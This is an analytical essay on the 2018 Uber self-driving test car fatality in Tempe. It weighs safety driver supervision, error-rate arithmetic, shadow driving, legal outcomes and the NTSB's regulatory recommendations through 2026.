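Uber adopted both main remedies when it returned to public roads in December 2018. It put two people in each car and made the one at the wheel responsible only for watching the road and taking over. That person could drive for no more than four hours a shift, with a break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes "begin" to address the failures of oversight.

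By then Templeton had come to think that one safety driver under computer monitoring was "actually probably enough". Vasquez's last glance somewhat supports this. It began six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have left her about three seconds to see Herzberg and brake. The system would probably have reported her to a supervisor well before that, because she had glanced away for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap. But a camera can check only where a driver's eyes are pointing, and Green's point about slower reactions applies to people who are looking at the road.

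Templeton compared safety drivers with users of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Tesla's customers have no special training and usually drive alone, yet he considered their safety record adequate. He reasoned that a trained employee with automated monitoring should do better.

This is weak evidence because Templeton gave no crash rates, and a fair comparison would need similar roads. Anthony had argued in 2018 that such systems are acceptable where people can easily use them safely, such as on limited-access highways. A prototype driving among pedestrians does not meet that condition. Tesla owners also choose when to switch Autopilot on, whereas a safety driver repeats an assigned route for hours.

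Templeton himself had called Autopilot owners "notoriously bad" at keeping their eyes on the road. The NTSB had already named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Google's experience is a reason to doubt that employees will be more careful. In 2013 it let staff commute in its cars and told them to watch the road, but some typed on their phones or fell asleep, and the company ended the trial within weeks.

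### The pedestrian's part

The car had the right of way, because Arizona law requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to yield. But the law also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". Templeton thought Herzberg had been tragically unwise to cross there without looking, but that any self-driving car must expect people to do so. He wrote that nobody can stop for someone who leaps off the kerb into the car's lane, but that she had crossed three and a half lanes of open road.

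There were good reasons to expect pedestrians at that spot. One of Templeton's readers pointed out that cities put up "no crossing" signs where many people cross. Herzberg's daughter, Christine Wood, told Smiley that she and her mother had often crossed there, sometimes to charge their phones at a socket in the median. Uber's operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them with moving dummies. Templeton suggested that developers mark such "illegal, but likely crossings" on their maps and have cars take extra care there.

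Templeton was somewhat harder on Herzberg after the NTSB's hearing. He said Uber had also had bad luck, because most people crossing a quiet road at night would have noticed the headlights, and she looked towards the car only about a second before it hit her. He wrote that investigators had attributed this to methamphetamine. In its final report, the board said only that drugs had possibly affected her judgement. It could not tell whether she had misjudged the car's approach or expected it to brake for her. Green calls her behaviour "probably the major cause" of her death, since she could have waited as long as she liked for a gap. Templeton never went that far, because he thought a test programme had to plan for oblivious pedestrians.

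### Settlements and charges

Templeton first suggested that Uber might escape liability, but two days later, by 21 March 2018, he thought a wrongful death lawsuit was possible. He expected Uber to be liable for its employee's mistakes under vicarious liability, which he said can extend to criminal law in extreme cases. He also thought that Vasquez might face legal trouble and that Uber would certainly fire her.

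Templeton was right about the civil claims. Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an amount the daughter put in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Because of these settlements, no court had to decide whether Uber was vicariously liable to the family. When Herzberg's daughter sued Arizona, the state argued that Uber was vicariously liable, but that case ended in dismissal. Uber suspended Vasquez, then laid her off with severance pay in May 2018, along with the rest of its Tempe operators.

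About a year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor announced that the state would not charge Uber. Michael Piccarreta, a defence lawyer who reviewed the case for Wired, said the company was "one step removed" and could argue that it had put a person in the car to prevent crashes. Green is right that only Vasquez, the safety driver, was prosecuted, but his claim that Uber escaped all liability overlooks the settlements.

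A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. To convict her, prosecutors would have had to show that she grossly departed from the care a reasonable person would take. The prosecutors treated her as a distracted driver. Her lawyers wanted the court to compare her with a reasonable operator of a self-driving car, and cited the NTSB's view that distraction is typical in that job.

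The case never reached a jury. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the plea agreement would make the offence a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

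## Testing unfinished cars on public roads

In Tempe, Uber's software and its safety driver failed within the same few seconds. Templeton's main argument in *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* is that a test programme should expect each of those failures and make it very unlikely that they happen together. People will cross roads where they shouldn't, prototype software will miss some of them, and safety drivers will sometimes look away. He wrote that a company has to work hard to prevent each of these and also plan for it to happen.

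Templeton started from ordinary driving, where people glance at passengers, adjust the controls and even send texts, mostly without crashing. A crash usually requires a hazard to appear while the driver is looking away, so its probability is close to the probability of a hazard multiplied by the probability of inattention. In a test car, the hazards are the software's mistakes, which the safety driver has to notice. He argued that testing puts the public in no extraordinary danger if the combined risk from the software and safety driver is no higher than that of a good human driver.

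Templeton compared testing unfinished cars on public roads to letting student drivers on the road with an instructor, and newly licensed teenagers on it alone, because nobody knows another way to make them good drivers. In *It certainly looks bad for Uber*, he estimated that developers could do only 0.1% of the necessary testing on tracks and in simulation. He gave no basis for that number, so it probably just means "very little". The comparison with learners also understates the cars' weaknesses, because a learner may brake late for a pedestrian but rarely mistakes one for a vehicle.

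### The combined error rate

Templeton gave a numerical example in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*. If the software misses something once every 100 miles and the safety driver catches 999 of every 1,000 misses, one miss goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. By his estimate, human drivers have a minor collision about every 100,000 miles and one that is reported to the police about every 500,000 miles. He therefore called 100,000 miles "just on the limit of possibly acceptable". At one uncaught miss per million miles, a test car would be safer than a typical car.

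The table applies Templeton's formula to Uber's reported 13 miles per intervention, and then to a much better car with a less attentive driver.

| Miles per software miss | Misses the safety driver catches | Miles per uncaught miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 999 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 13 | 999 in 1,000 | 13,000 |
| 13 | About 7,691 in 7,692 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 98 in 100 | 50,000 |

To get back to 100,000 miles, Uber's safety drivers could have let through only about one miss in 7,700. It is hard to believe that anyone supervising a car alone for a full shift could manage that.

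But safety drivers often take over as a precaution, so not every intervention prevents a collision. If only one in ten did, Uber's car would have made a dangerous mistake every 130 miles. A driver who caught 999 in 1,000 of those mistakes would miss one every 130,000 miles, which is within Templeton's limit.

Vasquez's record suggests that most interventions were precautionary. She spent about a third of her last trip looking down. If she had missed a third of the software's errors and each missed error had caused a collision, she would have crashed about every 38 miles, or every three and a half laps. She had driven the loop about 73 times without crashing that often, although she may have been more attentive on other nights. The useful figure is how often the car would have hit something if the driver had not intervened. Templeton guessed that Waymo's car would go more than 250,000 miles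 between such contacts, but noted that Waymo had not published the number.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, but as Templeton recognised, drivers pay less attention as the car improves. The last row of the table shows how this can make a better car more dangerous to test. In that row, the software makes a tenth as many mistakes as in Templeton's example, but the driver misses twenty times as large a share of them, so uncaught mistakes are twice as common.

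Another weakness of Templeton's benchmark is that it counts a scraped bumper and a death alike. In the United States, roughly one pedestrian dies for every 500 million miles driven. By May 2018, Waymo had driven close to 6 million miles in autonomous mode, which Templeton said was more than everyone else combined, so the whole industry had driven less than 12 million. If testing had been as safe for pedestrians as average driving, the chance of a death by then would have been around one in forty. A single death is weak evidence, and test cars spend more of their time on city streets, where pedestrians are at greater risk. But it suggests that a limit of one uncaught miss per 100,000 miles is too generous when some of those misses involve people.

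### Letting the software only watch

Anthony, a commenter on Templeton's *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, accepted that prototypes have bugs but objected to letting this one drive itself in traffic. He wrote that the car was not reliable enough for autonomous mode if Uber could not trust it to brake hard for someone in front of it. He wanted Uber to do more of what Templeton called shadow driving, in which a person drives while the software records what it detects and what it would have done. Engineers then search the recording for mistakes.

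Anthony argued under *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* that Uber could have used shadow driving to learn whether its software braked for obstacles that weren't there or mistook pedestrians for vehicles. Elsewhere he pointed out that shadow driving lets engineers compare the software with a human all the time, not only when a safety driver feels forced to take over. He also thought supervising an immature car was much harder than driving one, because the supervisor has to guess what the software is about to do and resist taking over whenever it drives slightly worse than a person would.

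Anthony distinguished testing from development. He wrote that a company tests a product it thinks might pass, but Uber was putting cars on the road that it knew would fail. He thought developers should do most development work without endangering people who had never agreed to take part.

Templeton objected mainly that shadow driving shows only what the software would do at each instant. If a human brakes for something ahead, the software might have braked 0.3 seconds later, still in plenty of time, but the recording can't show this because the human has already changed the situation. It also can't show how the software would have handled the consequences of its own manoeuvre. Anthony replied that a simulator could fill in the 0.3 seconds. He added that if the software had not detected the hazard by the time the human did, that was a bug regardless of what it would have done next.

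Anthony's argument is more convincing than Templeton's for the fault that mattered in Tempe. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and failed to predict her path, and neither error depended on who was driving. If a person had driven Uber's car past someone walking a bicycle across a road, the recording could have revealed the same errors. A reader called FKA made a similar point in a comment on *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, writing that engineers can search logs automatically for objects whose classification keeps changing. Templeton's objection is stronger for planning and braking, where the car's own actions determine what it faces next.

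Templeton also argued that shadow driving, though it needs only one employee, took cars away from full testing, and cars were scarcer than employees. If supervised testing was already as safe as ordinary driving, he argued, teams would learn less from shadow driving without making anyone safer. He pointed out that Waymo had been at fault in only one minor incident in nearly 6 million miles, and asked Anthony for data showing that any major team other than Uber was unsafe.

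Waymo's record is impressive. Templeton estimates that ordinary drivers would have had about 60 minor collisions over that distance, although he does not separate out those in which they were at fault. But Waymo is the most experienced team, and its record averages good years and bad, so it is weak evidence of how safe a newer team is in its first months on the road.

Templeton excluded Uber from his claim and accepted that there was "a good argument" for shadow driving in its case. He thereby conceded much of what Anthony wanted, because Anthony was talking about Uber and did not think supervised testing should be illegal. They still disagreed about how good a car must be before it leaves shadow driving.

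Templeton was not consistent about whether Uber was wrong to test such an unfinished car on public roads. In his first week of writing about the crash, he said that if the car could not detect such a pedestrian in time to stop, Uber had "no business testing at 40mph on a road like this". By late May he was arguing that the problem was poor supervision, not the decision to test a car that couldn't be trusted with emergency braking. His earlier position fits his own arithmetic better, because the worse the car is, the closer to perfect its supervisor has to be, and at some point no real person is good enough.

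Settling the matter would take two sets of figures. One is collisions per mile, by severity, for supervised test cars at each stage of development, compared with the same cars driven by people on the same roads. The other is the number of serious faults that developers discovered only because the software was in control. California requires companies to report crashes and, each year, how often their software disengaged or a safety driver took over. This annual count may do some harm. The NTSB cites a criticism by Philip Koopman and Osyk that counting disengagements has unintended effects. A developer can lower its count by letting the software carry on in doubtful situations, while a more cautious developer looks worse.

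### Was it really a self-driving car?

Another reader, sdcsighted, thought the preliminary report changed how Uber's car should be classified. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch for hazards and respond to them, as with Tesla's Autopilot. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged. sdcsighted argued that Uber's car was only Level 2 because Uber had left emergency braking to the safety driver. On that view, the software had not failed, because the safety driver was responsible for responding to Herzberg.

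Templeton rejected the claim that Uber's car was Level 2. He argued that Tesla was selling a product that people were meant to supervise at all times, whereas Uber was still developing a car to drive without anyone. Safety drivers in every prototype handle whatever the software can't. If that made a car Level 2, every test car would be Level 2, and the rules for testing self-driving cars would apply to none of them.

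According to Templeton, who helped draft California's self-driving rules, Uber had told the state that its supervised cars were like Teslas and needed no testing permit. The Department of Motor Vehicles rejected this claim, which was part of the reason Uber moved its testing to Arizona.

The NTSB also classified the car by its purpose, saying Uber intended it to be Level 4, a system that drives itself without human help within set limits. That seems right for deciding which rules apply, because otherwise a company could escape the testing rules by making its car less capable. But the classification does not show how dangerous the car was, and Templeton himself relied on its similarity to Autopilot to judge that. The classification made no practical difference in Arizona, because the state set no special conditions for testing with a person at the wheel.

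### Liability or rules

Templeton thought regulators should watch for signs that a company could not be trusted rather than design test procedures. He wrote that companies, especially Waymo, knew far more about testing than regulators did, and Waymo and Zoox had hired former heads of the government's safety agencies to help them. Seat belts, airbags and stability control had all reached the road before the law required them.

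Templeton also denied that this meant having no regulation, because unsafe driving was already illegal and anyone who caused a crash had to pay for the damage. He preferred to set a broad goal, "operate safely or face big consequences", and make the consequences frightening enough for executives to care. He argued that detailed rules freeze current practice, favour large companies over small ones and delay a technology that should eventually save lives.

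Anthony doubted that penalties on a company would restrain the people running it. An executive whose project is about to be cancelled may have little to lose by taking a risk, and the company pays if someone gets hurt. He wanted criminal penalties for executives, which would require rules clear enough for them to know what was forbidden. He also thought careful companies would welcome such rules, which stop careless competitors from undercutting them.

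The two came closest to testing their views when Templeton asked whether companies would really ignore a well-understood safety practice, and Anthony answered that Uber just had. Almost all other companies were using two people, as Templeton agreed, and sdcsighted suggested that making this compulsory would have burdened Waymo and Cruise very little. Templeton replied that regulations do harm as well as good, and tend to slow things down more than anyone intended. He thereby gave a reason for caution about rules in general without identifying much harm from this particular rule.

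Liability did not work especially well in this case either. Uber settled and avoided charges, although it lost its permission to test in Arizona. Templeton thought the damages might be lower because Herzberg was homeless, which is a problem for a system meant to make companies careful. Punitive damages were also unlikely, because the Arizona case law that Anthony found requires an "evil mind", such as knowingly creating a substantial risk of significant harm. Templeton thought a family would be sensible to accept a good settlement rather than gamble on proving that.

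One reader suggested that the authorities would never have allowed the tests if they had known how Uber's system worked. Templeton doubted that officials would have known enough to judge, or that anyone would have thought before the crash to write a rule about when a company may drop to one safety driver.

Pennsylvania wrote one four months after the crash. The NTSB compared its approach with those of two other states, as they stood in 2019:

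| State | Conditions for testing with a person at the wheel |
|---|---|
| California | A permit, operator training, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and disengagements |
| Pennsylvania | A voluntary application covering operator training, fatigue and inattention; above 25 mph, a second operator or enhanced training for a lone one |
| Arizona | None beyond those for ordinary vehicles |

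Officials in Pennsylvania told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their guidance. So regulators were able to write the rule Templeton had in mind, but did so after someone had died. Pennsylvania officials also required all six companies that applied to supply more information before they got a permit. California's regulations dated from 2014, and none of the conditions the NTSB lists would have required Uber to keep two people in the car.

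The NTSB wanted a review of this kind everywhere. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was inviting developers to publish safety self-assessments covering 12 areas. Only 16 had done so by late 2019, while 62 held testing permits in California. NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make them compulsory and check them for adequate safeguards, including monitoring of safety drivers. It also asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test, and to have experts review each application before approving it.

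The board acknowledged that writing a safety standard for a finished self-driving car is difficult, but distinguished this from the much easier task of checking whether a company has a sound plan for supervising an unfinished one. It agreed with Templeton that prototypes have flaws and that the danger depends on the safeguards around them, but it wanted someone outside the company to review those safeguards first.

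Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan or safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber could have drawn on guidelines for training and overseeing test operators that an SAE committee had published three years before the crash. The board told Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal way to set safety policy, find and reduce risks, check that the measures work and keep staff committed to them. An application form could have revealed that Uber lacked such a system, though the board admitted that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules make testing safer.

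At the November 2019 hearing, NTSB member Jennifer Homendy strongly criticized the lack of regulation. Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote afterwards that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second". Templeton reported Homendy's criticism in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* but repeated his earlier explanation for the light rules, that NHTSA and the states knew they did not yet have the skills to regulate a changing technology.

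In May 2018, Templeton predicted that companies would adopt better supervision without being told to, since free software for tracking a driver's gaze was already available. In the comments on his 2019 article, he said he did not know how many had done so but hoped it was most of them. Compulsory safety reports could have shown how many had.

### What became of the recommendations

Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but does not require it to carry them out, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*. Cost is the reason for many refusals. A regulator issuing a safety rule has to weigh its costs against its benefits, but the NTSB does not have to do this for its proposals.

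NHTSA declined to make the reports compulsory in March 2020. NHTSA (2020) wrote to the board that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety. It called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when understanding improved. This reasoning resembles Templeton's argument about expertise, but it is a weak answer to the first recommendation, because NHTSA could have required companies to disclose how they supervised their safety drivers before anyone agreed on how to grade the software.

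In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*, the NTSB responded to early federal work on rules for automated driving. It again listed risk management during road tests, state oversight and driver monitoring among the foundations of safety.

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which records decisions as late as September 2024, gives no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA or Arizona. In December 2020, the board closed its request that the motor vehicle administrators' association inform other states. In April 2024, it closed its recommendation to Uber, after another developer had bought the company's self-driving unit. According to the same summary, there are still no federal risk-management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads, and many states have none either.

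By 2026, much of the debate had moved on to vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, in response to a series of mishaps. The administration was also loosening older rules. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to let highly automated cars omit the brake pedal, on which Uber's whole emergency plan had depended. States were writing rules for driverless trucks as the trucks moved from testing into service, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits over the trucks.
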